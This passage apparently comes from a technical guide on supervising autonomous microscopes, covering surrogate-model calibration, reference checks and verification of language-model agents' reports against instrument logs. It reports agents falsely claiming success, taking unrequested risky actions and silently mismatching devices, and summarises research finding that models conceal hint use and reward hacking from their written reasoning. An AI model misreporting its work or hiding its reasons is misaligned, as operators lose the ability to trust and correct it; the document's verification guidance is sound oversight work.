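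The signs of the errors help distinguish a constant offset from understated uncertainties. A constant offset of 1.1 standard deviations would also put 44 per cent of results within one standard deviation of their predictions, but about 43 of the 50 results would lie on the same side of their predictions. That pattern suggests a change in beam current or calibration. If the errors are evenly split between high and low, the stated uncertainties are probably too small.

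All of this assumes that the 50 points are a fair sample, which they are not if the controller chose them. A controller looking for strong signals tends to choose points whose predictions happen to be too high. If 20 candidates all have a true value of 0.50, and their prediction errors are independent with a standard deviation of 0.10, matching the model's reported uncertainty, then on average 68 per cent of the predictions are within 0.10 of the truth. But the highest of the 20 averages 0.69 and is within 0.10 only about 3 per cent of the time. In theory, a Bayesian model whose assumptions were all correct would remain calibrated even at the selected points. Kalinin warns that DKL does not guarantee this.

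The bias can also hide a fault. A controller that measures where its model's predictions are most uncertain avoids structures with low predicted uncertainty. If the predictions for those structures are wrong, the controller never collects the data that would show it. In a trapped run, the 50 points may also be nearly identical, in which case "once in 3,000" is far too strong a claim.

A result of 22 out of 50 on the controller's own points is therefore a reason to test the model on random ones. The ten test spectra set aside at the start of the nanoparticle run are a weak test. An alarm raised when four or fewer of them fell within one standard deviation would wrongly flag about 6 per cent of calibrated models, and would catch only about half of the models whose true figure was 44 per cent. Picking every tenth position at random during the run would be better. The software records its prediction,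 takes the spectrum, computes the standardised error and then adds the spectrum to the training data, so the measurement isn't wasted. Each point also serves as a test only once, which matters because, as Kalinin points out, a policy can overfit to a small test set that it reuses.

Random positions mostly land on common structures, so they provide little information about rare ones. A calibrated model can also be useless if it predicts the average everywhere with a suitably wide uncertainty. The display should show the size of the errors as well as the percentage.

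### Overconfidence in deep kernel learning

DKL has a known way of becoming overconfident. Its training maximises the probability of the measurements under the model, called the marginal likelihood:

$$\log p(\mathbf{y})=-\tfrac12\log\lvert K+s^2I\rvert-\tfrac12\,\mathbf{y}^{\top}(K+s^2I)^{-1}\mathbf{y}+\text{constant}.$$

The first term penalises complexity and the second rewards a good fit. *The Promises and Pitfalls of Deep Kernel Learning* (Ober, Rasmussen and van der Wilk, 2021) shows that this balance can fail to prevent overfitting, contrary to the original claim by DKL's inventors that no further safeguard was needed. On a simple curve with 200 data points, DKL produced a jagged fit that was very inaccurate outside the range of the data, and it overfitted more than an ordinary neural network of the same design. Training from five different random starts gave noticeably different fits.

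They explain this by showing that once training has set the overall scale of the kernel, the second term always equals $-N/2$ for $N$ data points. One network can then do better than another only through the complexity term, which improves when the network makes all the points look alike. For two patches with similarity $\rho$ and no noise, the determinant in the complexity term is $1-\rho^2$, which drops from 0.75 to 0.02 as $\rho$ rises from 0.5 to 0.99. After a measurement at one patch, the displayed uncertainty at the other is $\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$, which drops from 0.87 to 0.14. A network that wrongly treats two structures as similar will therefore give low uncertainty for the unmeasured one.

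Four years later, the inventors disputed this explanation in *Response to Promises and Pitfalls of Deep Kernel Learning* (Wilson, Hu and colleagues, 2025). They point out that the best overall scale depends on the network and the data, so how well the model fits still affects the total through the scale. If the argument were right, they say, ordinary Gaussian processes would also make all points look alike, and their fits would be almost straight lines. The objection to the explanation is fair, but the note contains no new experiments and does not overturn the original ones. Ober and colleagues also observed similarities close to one across their whole curve, and fits where points looked less alike had a worse marginal likelihood. Wilson and colleagues accept that a high marginal likelihood does not always mean good predictions. *Meta-learning Adaptive Deep Kernel Gaussian Processes for Molecular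 Property Prediction* (2022) had already repeated this warning for small datasets, the kind a microscope run produces.

Several remedies have some evidence behind them:

- **Averaging over many plausible networks.** Ober and colleagues trained DKL to estimate people's ages from photographs. The error was 0.04 on the training images and 0.40 on new ones, in normalised units, and an ordinary network did just as badly. Sampling many networks instead of fitting one cut the error on new images to 0.16 for both. It takes more memory and makes each prediction slower.
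- **Training on small random batches.** This helped in most of their tests, but a run with 20 spectra leaves little to divide into batches.
- **Training the network beforehand and then freezing it.** In the age test, this lowered the error from 0.40 to about 0.31, though results varied a lot between repeats. A laboratory would need earlier data from a similar sample.
- **Changing the training target.** Wilson and colleagues recommend the conditional marginal likelihood, which scores how well the model predicts some of the data given the rest. They report that it helps most when data are scarce.
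- **Penalising large network weights.** Wilson and colleagues call this reasonable, but Ober and colleagues used a small penalty in their regression tests and still saw severe overfitting.

Neither group tested microscopy data, so a laboratory has to check calibration on its own instrument. An easy first check is to refit the model from several random starts. If five refits predict 0.80, 0.55, 0.72, 0.40 and 0.63 for the next point, their standard deviation is about 0.15, and a single model that gives an uncertainty of 0.05 for that point is overconfident. Agreement among the refits is less informative, because all five learned from the same spectra and may share a mistake.

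As another precaution, Kalinin multiplies uncertainty-based rewards in his simulations by $N/(N+N_0)$, where $N$ is the number of spectra so far and $N_0$ comes from earlier data. This makes the model's own uncertainty count for less at the start. He warns that a model with plenty of data can still be overconfident.

### Repeat measurements and reference areas

Refitting cannot reveal a fault in the instrument, because every refit uses the same faulty data. Measuring the same spot again is the simplest independent check. If the model predicted 0.80, the first spectrum gave 0.40 and the repeat gives 0.79, the first reading was probably a glitch. If the repeat gives 0.41, the reading is reproducible, but a lasting fault would reproduce it too. Repeats also show how much of the scatter is measurement noise, which is needed for the calibration check.

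Repeating a measurement at the same spot is little use on ferroelectrics and beam-sensitive samples, because taking the first spectrum changes the spot. The alternative is to measure fresh spots in a reference area, a uniform part of the sample with room for many of them.

For the nanoparticle run, the operator could take five reference spectra at the start and two at each of the four pauses. At about five seconds each, the 13 spectra would add just over a minute to a 17-minute run. A shift of about 2.5 times the measurement noise between the first five and a later pair would stand out. The surrogate model would not contribute to such a shift, since the area is uniform and each spot is fresh. According to Kalinin, likely causes in electron energy-loss spectroscopy include movement of the energy axis, detector gain, background subtraction and beam current, all of which can change the number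 assigned to the same material. If the reference spectra stay steady, the model or the sample is the more likely cause of the problem, but the position may still have drifted, which a uniform area can't reveal.

### Classifiers of tip and image quality

A classifier can check the tip more often than a person can. Some networks described in *How scanning probe microscopy can be supported by Artificial Intelligence* (2024) assess the tip from small pieces of the image that contain dangling bonds, which are unpaired chemical bonds at the surface. Dangling bonds make good test objects because they are so small that their images mostly reflect the shape of the tip. For example, a tip with two points may show each bond twice.

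A classifier with good reported accuracy can still raise many false alarms. *AI-equipped scanning probe microscopy for autonomous site-specific atomic-level characterization at room temperature* (2024) describes a network that sorts images of one silicon surface into 11 tip and surface conditions, four of which are good enough for measurement. Its accuracy in the group's earlier studies was 87 to 90 per cent. Suppose a classifier is right 90 per cent of the time for good and bad tips alike, and 10 of 200 images come from a bad tip. It will flag 9 of the bad images and 19 of the good ones, so about two out of three alarms will be false. An alarm should therefore trigger a reference measurement before anyone reshapes the tip. The reported accuracy is for a surface with a well-known atomic pattern, so a laboratory with a different sample would have to measure the classifier's accuracy on that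 sample.

Simple rules can fail to distinguish a fault in the microscope tip from a feature of the sample. The system in *Precise large-scale chemical transformations on surfaces* (2024) tests a reshaped tip by looking for molecules in an image 20 nanometres wide. By default, it pushes the tip deeper into the surface after four failures. But it may find no molecules either because the tip is bad or because that patch of surface has none. Cheng and colleagues calculated a quality score for each tunnelling-microscope image but relied on a human expert to decide whether a run had succeeded. In one image, small bumps on the surface changed the frequency pattern although the tip was stable.

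### Quality filters and real discoveries

A filter that rejects poor spectra can also reject spectra that show new physics. Chowdhury and colleagues built a filter on the assumption that the tip's response near resonance should follow the curve of a simple oscillator, and scored each spectrum by how well that curve fitted it. A Gaussian process then predicted the score at positions not yet measured, and the controller avoided positions with a predicted score below 0.30. In the test with artificial noise, the final error was 0.0307, lower than with either random sampling or the unfiltered controller.

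The test suited the filter, because the noise stayed in one place and the error was calculated only on clean spectra. A tip that failed halfway through a run would be a different problem, because the quality of the spectra would depend on time instead of position. In live runs, an expert adjusted the threshold at each stage, and Chowdhury and colleagues counted it as a success when the controller avoided places with weak switching. But weak switching can be a real property of the material. The filter that Pratiush and colleagues used has the same limitation. It compares each loop with a wide-open reference loop, so a good measurement of an in-plane domain gets a low score.

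A person should review any spectrum with a low score, even if the controller leaves it out of the model. The spectrum is more likely to be a discovery if the reference area is steady, a new image shows no drift, and the same odd spectrum appears at several separate examples of the structure but not at similar structures nearby.

Even then, the operator has only ruled out some faults. An experiment on a barium titanate film, cited by Kalinin, went further by using new measurements to choose between competing physical models. It found that the speed of the domain walls controls how the domains grow. An operator with an odd spectrum can do something similar on a small scale by writing down what they would expect to measure if the cause were a fault and if it were a real effect, then measuring at a spot where the two predictions differ.

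## Checking what a language-model agent says and does

A language-model agent reports on its own work as it goes. It may announce that it has repaired a tip, found the best focus or reached a fresh part of the sample, and the operator has to decide whether to believe it. Four records help:

- The plan lists the steps the agent intends to take, like the to-do list that TEM Agent wrote for its tilt series.
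- The stated reasons are the text in which the agent explains a step, either in a message to the operator or in the reasoning that some models write before they act.
- The commands are the tool calls exactly as the model issued them.
- The readbacks are the values and images that the instrument returned.

### Why commands and readbacks carry more weight

The model writes both the plan and the reasons, so neither is independent evidence of what happened. The harness logs each command sent to the instrument, and the readback comes from the instrument itself. If the agent cannot write to the log, a mistaken account of a step cannot change either record.

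The log can also help an operator check commands that never reach the instrument. *Schema-Bound LLM Control of Scientific Instrumentation through Model Context Protocol Skills* describes a test on a simulated microscope in which a user told an agent to tilt the stage to 95 degrees. The software refused the call because the limit was 80 degrees, and it logged the error with the name of the tool and the setting. The agent reported the refusal and proposed a smaller tilt. If the agent had not reported the refusal, the operator could still have found the attempt in the log.

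Readbacks often support a narrower claim than the agent makes. Wall and colleagues asked TEM Agent to adjust the focus until the standard deviation of the image brightness peaked, then take an image at that setting. This number is a rough measure of focus because a sharp image usually has more contrast. The agent changed the focus in 20-nanometre steps, stopped when the number fell, went back one step and reported that it had found the optimal focus, with a maximum of 1811.02. The new image gave 1805.81. The readbacks show that the chosen setting was the best of those tried and that a repeat agreed to within 0.3 per cent, but they don't rule out a better focus further along, because the search ended at the first drop.

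The agent's plan and reasons are still useful because they show the operator what the agent expected. If the plan was to move to a clean area and the next image is full of debris, the step failed even though the instrument executed the command. A list of commands alone would not show the purpose of the move.

### Whether stated reasons reflect what drives an action

Researchers call a stated reason faithful if it reflects what led the model to its output. In a common test, they add a hint to a question, such as a suggested answer. If the hint changes the model's answer but the written reasoning never mentions it, the reasoning has left out a cause of the answer.

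*One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026) summarises tests of this kind that Chen and colleagues (not the group behind the transparency model) published in 2025. With six types of hint, models that used the hint disclosed it in well under 20 per cent of cases. Training that rewarded good outcomes increased disclosure at first, then stopped helping. Models that had learned to exploit flaws in their reward did not disclose this in their reasoning either, even though nobody had trained them to hide it from a monitor. Chen and colleagues concluded that reading a model's reasoning can reveal bad behaviour but cannot rule it out. An operator should therefore act on a worrying passage, such as a plan to exceed a limit, but treat a reassuring passage as only weak evidence that the agent is behaving well.

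Faithfulness also varies with the model and the task. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes a comparison in which models trained to reason at length were much more faithful than others, though it used only one type of hint and one set of multiple-choice questions. According to *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest*, the written reasoning influences the answer more when the problem needs more computation. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) also links this influence to task difficulty, based on a test that inserts errors into the reasoning and checks whether the model's continuation follows them. If this carries over to instruments, an agent's written reasoning may have little to do with why it takes a routine step, such as refocusing after a tilt, but may have more influence on what it does about a puzzling image.

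Disrupting a model's reasoning and counting how often its action changes exaggerates the reasoning's influence on the action, according to *Why2Speak* (2026), which studies models that choose whether to act or abstain during conversations. This is because breaking the usual format changes the model's behaviour by itself. Comparing partial reasoning with neutral filler text gave a fairer estimate, and showed that the content of the reasoning had a modest but statistically reliable effect.

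In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) instead edited the prompt. In one example, a model misdescribed the range of a short computer function in 26 of 30 responses. The function's inputs were named "max" and "min", although "max" was not the largest value the function could return. Renaming them "a" and "b" reduced the error to 1 of 30 responses, so the names had caused most of the errors. The group also applied the method to models with visible reasoning and found many behaviours whose causes were hard to predict even from that reasoning.

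Researchers also tested three tools that read a model's internal activity. Another language model had to predict which edits would change the first model's behaviour, and it did no better with any of the tools than with the transcript alone. This result gives a laboratory no reason to add any of them to the operator's display. They may be useful for other purposes, since similar tools have helped uncover behaviours deliberately trained into a model.

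A laboratory could use the editing method when it reviews a run. Suppose an agent says it withdrew the tip because an image showed a bump. The software can ask the model for the next command 30 times with the original record and 30 times with a flat image replacing the one that showed the bump, without sending any of the commands to the instrument. If the model chooses to withdraw the tip 27 times with the bump and 25 times without it, the bump was probably not the main reason. This check is possible only if the laboratory saved everything the model received before that step, including its instructions and notes. A full investigation cost Karvonen and colleagues about one to two dollars, though long instrument records with images would cost more. None of these studies tested an agent that was running a microscope, so their percentages do not apply directly to one.

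### How Quailbot's agents learned to condition a tip

Cheng and colleagues tested Quailbot on a task where an operator can compare the agent's reports with images. The task was tip conditioning, which means reshaping the tip of a scanning tunnelling microscope until it gives reliable images. The result depends on the arrangement of atoms at the very end of the tip, which nobody can observe directly during the experiment. The group used tungsten tips on iron telluride at 4.5 kelvin. It mainly tested GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, with the less capable GPT-5.4 mini for comparison.

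Before working alone, the agent worked under an operator's supervision. At first it had to ask permission before acting, and the operator later gave it more freedom. The operator watched the instrument's screen and the agent's transcript and sent corrections. The agent learned about tip shaking, in which the tip repeatedly presses into the surface in a controlled way, and about voltage pulses between tip and sample. It also learned to distinguish dirt on the surface from distortions caused by the tip.

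The agent saved what it learned as written procedures and notes on local conditions. One note described a sequence of motor steps that was safe on this sample but dangerous on another. By the end of the experiments, the agent had 40 notes. An operator should read them before a run, because the agent will rely on them and a wrong note could make it repeat the same mistake.

In the apprenticeship's final run, the agent made one mistake that was not obvious from the readbacks. It ramped gradually to the shaking amplitude, which made each shake last far longer than planned. The operator noticed and corrected the mistake. The run produced a stable tip that could resolve atoms, but only after two messages from the operator.

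Before a run, the operator writes a file that specifies which readbacks follow each action, so the agent cannot skip a check after a step it predicts will succeed. The harness logs any readback that fails and any command it rejects.

### Two runs without further messages

In two runs, the operator deliberately damaged the tip before the agent started. The agent received one prompt and worked without further human messages until it reported that it had finished.

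The first run, with GPT-5.6 Sol, took 70.8 minutes. At the start, the tip had a doubled end and the image showed no atomic lattice. The agent used tip shaking with a feedback gain one tenth of the value it had learned, which made the shaking gentler. When a partial scan showed a protrusion rising towards the tip, the agent stopped the scan and withdrew. Later it found a triangular piece of debris where it had expected a clean area, so it lengthened its next move by half, to 3,000 motor steps. The final image, 50 nanometres wide, showed the lattice.

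After the run, an expert in tunnelling microscopy checked the raw images and confirmed the result. The group also calculated a score called BraggZ from each image. A regular lattice produces sharp peaks in an image's Fourier transform, which splits the image into repeating patterns. The score measures how far four of these peaks rise above their surroundings:

$$\text{BraggZ}=\frac{1}{4}\sum_{i=1}^{4}\frac{S_i-B}{D}.$$

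Here $S_i$ is the strength of peak $i$, $B$ is the median strength of the background, and $D$ is the background's typical deviation from that median. The score rose from 20.7 before the run to 295.4 at the end.

Some of the rise in the score may have come from the imaging settings. The group took the first image at 1,000 millivolts and 10 picoamperes, and the last at 100 millivolts and 200 picoamperes. The later settings bring the tip closer to the surface, which usually makes atoms stand out more. The expert's check and the visible lattice still support the agent's claim, but the scores can only be compared fairly if both images use the same settings. The score also needs reference values, since an image with no visible lattice scored 20.7 instead of zero.

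The second run used Claude Opus 5 and a different tip. The walker, the motor that moves the tip over long distances, had jammed, and the prompt included this information. The agent made four short moves of 200 to 500 steps and checked the result after each one. It finished after 116 minutes of active operation with a score of 79.5, and the expert accepted this tip too. The score was lower partly because the image had a stronger background.

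This run also shows that a list of commands is not enough to tell whether an action worked. The agent applied two identical pulses of 5 volts for one millisecond, each 216 nanometres away from the area it was imaging. Images of the same area before and after each pulse showed that the first made the tip worse and the second sharpened it. The command log would have been the same if both pulses had failed.

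GPT-5.4 mini received the same prompt with the same jam but did not produce a usable tip. After moves of 200 and 500 steps, it repeatedly ordered moves of 1,000 to 3,000 steps. A single such run is weak evidence about the two models, but it shows that telling an agent about a fault does not guarantee that it will change its approach.

### When the agents' explanations were wrong

In the clearest false report, the agent claimed to have resolved the lattice with the tip that the operator had secretly bent. After the operator rejected the claim, the agent kept working and eventually got a stable tip over a clean area. It still had not resolved the lattice when it stopped, having tried every procedure it had.

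During this run, the agent reported that the current kept reaching 3 nanoamperes, a sign that the tip was hitting the surface. The recorded current showed these spikes over smooth ground rather than over the scattered debris, where a collision would have been more likely. The agent noticed the mismatch and suggested that a second point on the tip was also carrying current. It never identified the bend, though Cheng and colleagues caution that the available readbacks may not have contained enough information to identify it.

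When the operator took over, the best image scored 46.0, above the starting images' range of 20.7 to 41.6, but its peaks appeared along only one direction of the lattice. An average can hide this, because values of 92 and 0 for the two directions average 46, just as two values of 46 do. The four peaks provide only these two independent values, since peaks on opposite sides of the centre always have equal strength in the Fourier transform of an ordinary image. A display should therefore show the two directions separately.

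A different problem followed when the operator fitted a straight tip. After 222 minutes, the agent had found no clean area within reach and recommended replacing or mechanically reshaping the tip. The operator instead turned the sample holder by 120 degrees, which exposed a new region. The agent could not have done this because the rotation had no software control. After the turn, the agent reported success within 29 minutes, using only one mild shake and no pulses. The tip had probably been nearly good enough already, and the sample's surface had been the main obstacle.

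The agent also found the walker jam hard to recognise without a warning. At first it suggested that the tip had moved off the crystal onto the glue that held it, and it ordered longer moves. Later it stated that the number of steps commanded did not establish how far the tip had moved. After the operator told it about the jam and raised the motor's drive voltage from 170 to 180 volts, the agent ordered three moves of 2,000 steps each. The group later compared defects visible in images taken before and after these 6,000 steps and found that the tip had moved only about 6.5 nanometres. The agent still produced a tip that passed the expert's check, so its wrong belief about the tip's position did not make its final claim false.

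The images that revealed the jam were already in the record. Software could have compared them after each move and reported either the distance travelled or that it could not find matching defects. A laboratory should make this measurement after every long move, because a completed motor command does not show that anything moved.

### What two benchmarks measured

Quailbot's runs are detailed but few. Two benchmarks provide larger samples, though neither gives an error rate that a laboratory can apply directly to its own agent.

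In *Evaluating large language model agents for automation of atomic force microscopy*, Mandal, Soni and colleagues (2025) wrote 100 tasks for a real atomic force microscope. Some needed only the instrument's documentation, while others also needed image analysis or calculation. The group ran each task three times with each of four models from 2024. For each model, the table gives the share of its 300 trials that failed and the most common type of error.

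| Model | Failed trials | Largest type of error, as a share of all trials |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 29% | Faulty code, 21.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 51.6% | Passing the task to the wrong agent, 28.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 60.6% | Faulty code, 32.0% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 66.6% | Faulty code, 32.0% |

"The wrong agent" refers to the system's two agents, one that ran the microscope and one that analysed data. Newer models would probably make fewer of these errors. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had scored higher than GPT-4o in earlier tests of materials knowledge, so a model that answered questions about an instrument well could not necessarily run it.

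GPT-4o succeeded in 71 per cent of individual trials and on 65 per cent of tasks, where a task counted as a success only if all three trials succeeded. If failures had been spread randomly across trials, only about 36 per cent of tasks would have succeeded all three times. GPT-4o therefore seems to have failed mostly on the same tasks each time, so repeating a task would be a poor way to find its errors. This conclusion depends on the rule for counting successes, which Mandal and colleagues may not have applied everywhere, since their 32.8 per cent for GPT-3.5 Turbo doesn't correspond to a whole number of tasks out of 100.

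An operator who read only the final answer would miss some failures. When told only to change the cantilever, the flexible arm that carries the tip, GPT-4o also made potentially risky tip movements. Mandal and colleagues call such unrequested actions "sleepwalking", and the final result was sometimes correct despite them. GPT-4o failed to follow instructions in 5.7 per cent of its trials, or about 17 of 300. The operator can catch these failures by comparing the commands with the request.

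Johnson and Abshire (2026), in *Agentic self-driving microscopy benchmarks support qualification but do not necessarily generalize*, tested agents for X-ray microscopes made by ZEISS, their employer. They used 53 tests, from single instrument actions to complete workflows, and recorded 1,949 runs on simulated and real microscopes. The 105 configurations varied in the number of agents, the documents available to them and other settings. The five models were Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7, Sonnet 4 and Opus 4.5, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.1.

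Johnson and Abshire trained a statistical model to predict which runs would pass. They measured it by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen passing run above a randomly chosen failing one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance. The model's AUC was about 0.78 for new configurations on familiar tests, but only 0.55 for tests left out of the training data. It had mostly learned which tests were hard, and could not predict which configuration would do best on a new test.

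The agents did succeed in some runs on five additional tasks, in which an agent centred a plastic object about 29 millimetres wide, measured it, chose an exposure, recorded a three-dimensional scan and counted the pores larger than one millimetre, of which there were five. Because the group knew the answers in advance, it could check each result without relying on the agent's account. A laboratory can do the same with a reference sample, using its own workflows and repeating the tests after software updates.

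Counting the pores was the least reliable step over three repeats, because the agent wrote new analysis code each time. Moving the stage and calculating the magnification worked more consistently, because the agent called fixed tools that used the instrument's calibration. These results and the coding errors in the atomic force benchmark suggest that numbers from newly written code deserve an extra check. The log should include the code so that somebody can rerun it.

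A pass or fail result can also hide what happened. Systems with two agents more often exceeded limits on time or calls, while single agents more often failed because they completed the task without using the exact tool the test expected. Johnson and Abshire point out that a plausible final answer does not prove that the microscope moved correctly, and that an unexpected sequence of actions can still give a correct measurement. A laboratory should report the agent's final answer and its actions separately.

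Their logs also listed every piece of documentation that the software retrieved for an agent, 49,109 retrievals in all. Some of the documents gave obsolete instructions or mentioned tools that no longer existed. If an agent makes a strange choice, a reviewer can check whether it had been given one of these documents.

### How working systems expose actions

Lightfall, a control platform for X-ray beamlines, keeps the most complete record of commands among the systems described here. *Lightfall* (Pandolfi, Guenzing and colleagues, 2026) describes a logbook that stores every tool call with all its settings and the identity of the logged-in user. In one session, a scientist asked in plain language for an automatic scan along two axes. The logbook stored the tool calls with an identifier for the resulting data, so a reviewer could trace the request to the measurements. Lightfall also prompts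 for confirmation before large motor moves.

A complete log can still label a reading with the wrong device. A scientist asked Lightfall's agent to build a control panel, which required matching everyday names for the motors to their names in the system. The agent marked one match as uncertain but connected "LL Z" to the wrong device without warning. The scientist corrected both. Otherwise, the panel would have shown a real measurement from the wrong motor. The log should therefore include the device's system name as well as the label on the screen, and operators should not assume that an agent will flag every doubtful match. Pandolfi and colleagues were still testing Lightfall at one beamline, and their observations on panel design come from 10 to 20 requests made with a developer present.

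AgentKerr, the magnetic-imaging system built by Leutner and colleagues, has a live monitor where researchers can follow the experiment and send messages. The system currently operates the microscope through the manufacturer's software by replaying recorded mouse and keyboard actions with new values. It then reads the text on the screen to verify the change. This can confirm that the software shows the requested magnetic field, but confirming the field at the sample would require a sensor.

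For its main readback, AgentKerr uses a neural network that finds each skyrmion in the live image and returns its position, size and shape. A plot of the average shape after every decision makes the failed seventh step easy to find. But the agent can adjust how the software processes images before and after the network analyses them. A change in these settings could look like a change in the sample, so the operator needs the raw image and a record of the processing.

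The operator of TEM Agent can follow the agent's to-do list and open the images it saves to disk, which the agent never receives. The agent also writes notes about experiments into a database and searches old notes when it plans new experiments. A note with a wrong calibration could mislead the agent in a later run. The database should mark which notes an agent wrote and link each one to the measurement it is based on.

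### A log entry for a claim of success

The invented entry below combines the problems of the jammed walker and the bent tip. The right-hand column shows who or what produced each item, so the operator can separate the agent's account from the evidence.

| Item | Entry | Produced by |
|---|---|---|
| Request | Move to a fresh area and prepare a tip that resolves the lattice | Operator |
| Claim | "Fresh area reached. Lattice resolved. Tip ready." | Agent |
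| Plan | Step 6 of 6: leave the area with debris and take a final image | Agent |
| Stated reason | "The last image showed debris, so I moved further along Y." | Agent |
| Command | 14:02:10, coarse walker, +Y, 2,000 steps | Harness |
| Limit check | Allowed; the limit is 3,000 steps | Harness |
| Execution | 14:02:31, motor command completed without error | Instrument |
| Images | One before and one after the move, both 50 nm wide, at 100 mV and 200 pA; links to the raw files | Instrument |
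| Distance moved | 2 nm along Y, from 14 matching defects | Fixed analysis tool, version 1.3 |
| Lattice score | 91 in one direction, 2 in the other; average 46.5. Before the move: 30 and 32; average 31 | Fixed analysis tool, version 1.3 |
| Failed or missing readbacks | None | Harness |
| Context | Model version, instructions, saved notes and documents retrieved; links to copies | Harness |
| Verdict | Rejected: same area, and lattice visible in only one direction | Operator |

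The motor command succeeded and the average score rose, so a shorter entry could have made the claim look true. Before accepting it, the operator would want to see a displacement larger than the image width, or two images with no defects in common. Both lattice directions should also score about as high as they did for tips an expert had already approved on the same material, and a second scan of the new area should give the same result.

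## Deciding when to override and how to correct the controller

Before overriding the controller because of a warning on the display, the operator has to weigh the chance that something is really wrong against the downsides of each possible response.

### What a warning is worth

Suppose the software checks a run at regular intervals, and a real fault is present in 5 per cent of the checks. The software flags 80 per cent of the faults, but it also raises a false alarm in 10 per cent of the checks where nothing is wrong. Out of 1,000 checks, 50 involve a fault and 40 of those produce a flag. The other 950 produce 95 false alarms. The chance that a flag means a fault is therefore

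$$P(\text{fault}\mid\text{flag})=\frac{40}{40+95}\approx 0.30.$$

If a missed fault wastes 60 minutes, ignoring the flag loses about 18 minutes on average. That justifies a 5-minute check but not a 20-minute restart.

Checking first is still the better choice even when a restart may have to follow. If the check finds every fault and the operator restarts only when it finds one, the average time lost is $5+0.30\times20$, or about 11 minutes. For any probability of a fault $p$, the average time lost is $60p$ minutes for continuing, $5+20p$ for checking first, and 20 for restarting at once. With these figures, the operator should continue if $p$ is below 12.5 per cent, restart at once if it is above 75 per cent, and check first in between.

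If a second flag had the same error rates and was independent of the first, it would raise the probability to 77 per cent, just enough to justify restarting without a check. Two warnings computed from the same surrogate model are not independent, but a poor prediction followed by a shift in the reference area is much closer to being two independent flags.

The answer also depends on how common faults are. If they occur in only 1 per cent of checks, a flag means a fault about 7 per cent of the time and ignoring it loses 4.5 minutes on average, so even the 5-minute check isn't worthwhile. A laboratory therefore needs to estimate its own fault rate, which it can do from the logs of past runs. Some faults take so long to repair that automatic limits should guard against them, rather than leaving the operator to wait for a flag. At the original 5 per cent rate, a fault is still present in 1.2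 per cent of unflagged checks. If that fault requires ten hours of tip repair, continuing loses about 7 minutes per unflagged check on average.

### Which signs should trigger a closer look

High uncertainty is a poor trigger for intervention. An alarm based on it would probably have kept sounding in the in-plane domains of the lead titanate film, however many spectra the controller took. It could also sound just as a correction starts to work. When Slautin and colleagues freed a replayed run that had been stuck around a few points, the average uncertainty and its spread both jumped because the controller had started to measure unfamiliar structures again. A smooth uncertainty curve together with tightly clustered measurement positions is better evidence that a run needs correcting.

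Another possible trigger is a flat acquisition function, in which every candidate gets nearly the same score. This is normal at the start of a run, when the model can't yet tell the structures apart. Later it may mean the search has finished or the model is overconfident. Suppose the best value so far is 1.0, and the model predicts 0.8 with an uncertainty of 0.05 for every remaining candidate. The expected improvement is then less than one millionth for each, so stopping looks sensible. But if the true uncertainty is 0.20, each candidate has a 16 per cent chance of beating the best value, and the expected improvement is about 0.017. The operator should check the model's calibration before stopping a run because the function is flat.

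The software also needs a definition of "flat". One option is to compare the gap between the highest and median scores with the measurement noise, since the upper confidence bound and expected improvement both have the same units as the scalarizer. If the gap is much smaller than the noise, the ranking means little in practice, and the operator can pick a point for other reasons while losing almost nothing.

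### Changing the exploration weight or the target

Adjusting the exploration weight $\beta$ is the mildest correction, because the operator can change the setting back at the next step. It suits a run that is working but has reached a different stage.

Raising the exploration weight $\beta$ may not free a trapped run. As $\beta$ grows, the upper confidence bound ranks candidates more like maximum uncertainty does, and Slautin and colleagues think that all three acquisition functions have local peaks at the trapping points. They list changing the exploration weight or acquisition function among the possible remedies, but tested neither.

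Changing the scalarizer is a stronger correction because it gives the controller a different goal. The software can rescore the saved spectra and continue without losing data. The new scalarizer has to differ enough from the old one to change the controller's choices. Slautin and colleagues suggest switching from the area of the hysteresis loop to its width or height. On their film, loop height varied in much the same way as loop area, so switching to width would be more likely to send the controller to new locations.

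An operator may recognise an interesting spectrum but be unable to write a rule for identifying one. BOARS, the Bayesian Optimized Active Recommender System, instead builds the target from the operator's votes on the spectra. This applies the expert's judgement where it has the most influence, because every later measurement depends on the target.

For the same reason, a careless vote does more harm than a badly chosen point. For example, an operator who favours spectra because they look clean may train the controller to select for low noise instead of the physics of interest. Showing the operator a few spectra again, in a different order, would reveal whether the votes are consistent. The operator should also be able to reopen the voting later, because the first few spectra may not include the most interesting kind.

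### Adding seed points to free a trapped run

In their lead titanate replays, Slautin and colleagues tested a correction that takes control from the optimiser for a few steps. It adds seed points, like the five measured at the start of each run before the controller starts choosing points.

They first looked at whether better starting points would prevent exploratory stagnation. They chose the points from the latent-space map of image patches in three ways. The first followed the map's density, so common structures came up most often, as in ordinary random sampling. The second spread the points evenly over the occupied part of the map, which favoured variety. The third spread them over the whole map, including empty areas, and took the real patch nearest each point, which favoured rare structures at the edge.

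The choice of seeding method affected the average uncertainty for roughly the first 10 to 20 steps. Sampling the occupied part evenly gave the lowest values when the acquisition function was maximum uncertainty, and sampling by density gave the lowest when it was expected improvement. The choice made no notable difference to how often runs stagnated, so careful seeding does not replace watching the run, at least on a film like this one.

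The group then tried adding five seed points in the middle of a run. After 20 steps, the software split each run into two branches. The controller continued undisturbed in one branch, while in the other an intervention set the next five positions before the controller resumed.

The operator could intervene in two ways. Regional exclusion removed the trapping structures, and others like them, from the latent-space map and sampled from what remained. Regional prioritising sampled from an area of the map that the operator considered promising. The operator could also click on a structure in the image, and the software would find the area around it on the map. This directed the controller to a class of similar structures instead of a single object.

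Without an intervention, 3 of 15 runs stagnated under each of the two acquisition functions tested. The table shows what the added points did.

| Source of the five added points | Maximum uncertainty | Expected improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Anywhere except the trapping structures | Freed 2 of 3 runs | Freed 1 of 3 runs, but kept 2 others trapped |
| A region with much higher values than the trap | Freed 3 of 3 runs | Freed trapped runs |
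| A region with much lower values than the trap | Freed 1 of 3 runs | Freed none of 3 runs |

The other two in the top row had recovered on their own in the undisturbed branch. The intervention therefore increased the number of stagnating runs under expected improvement from three to four. According to the paper's conclusion, only prioritising freed runs under expected improvement, but exclusion also freed one.

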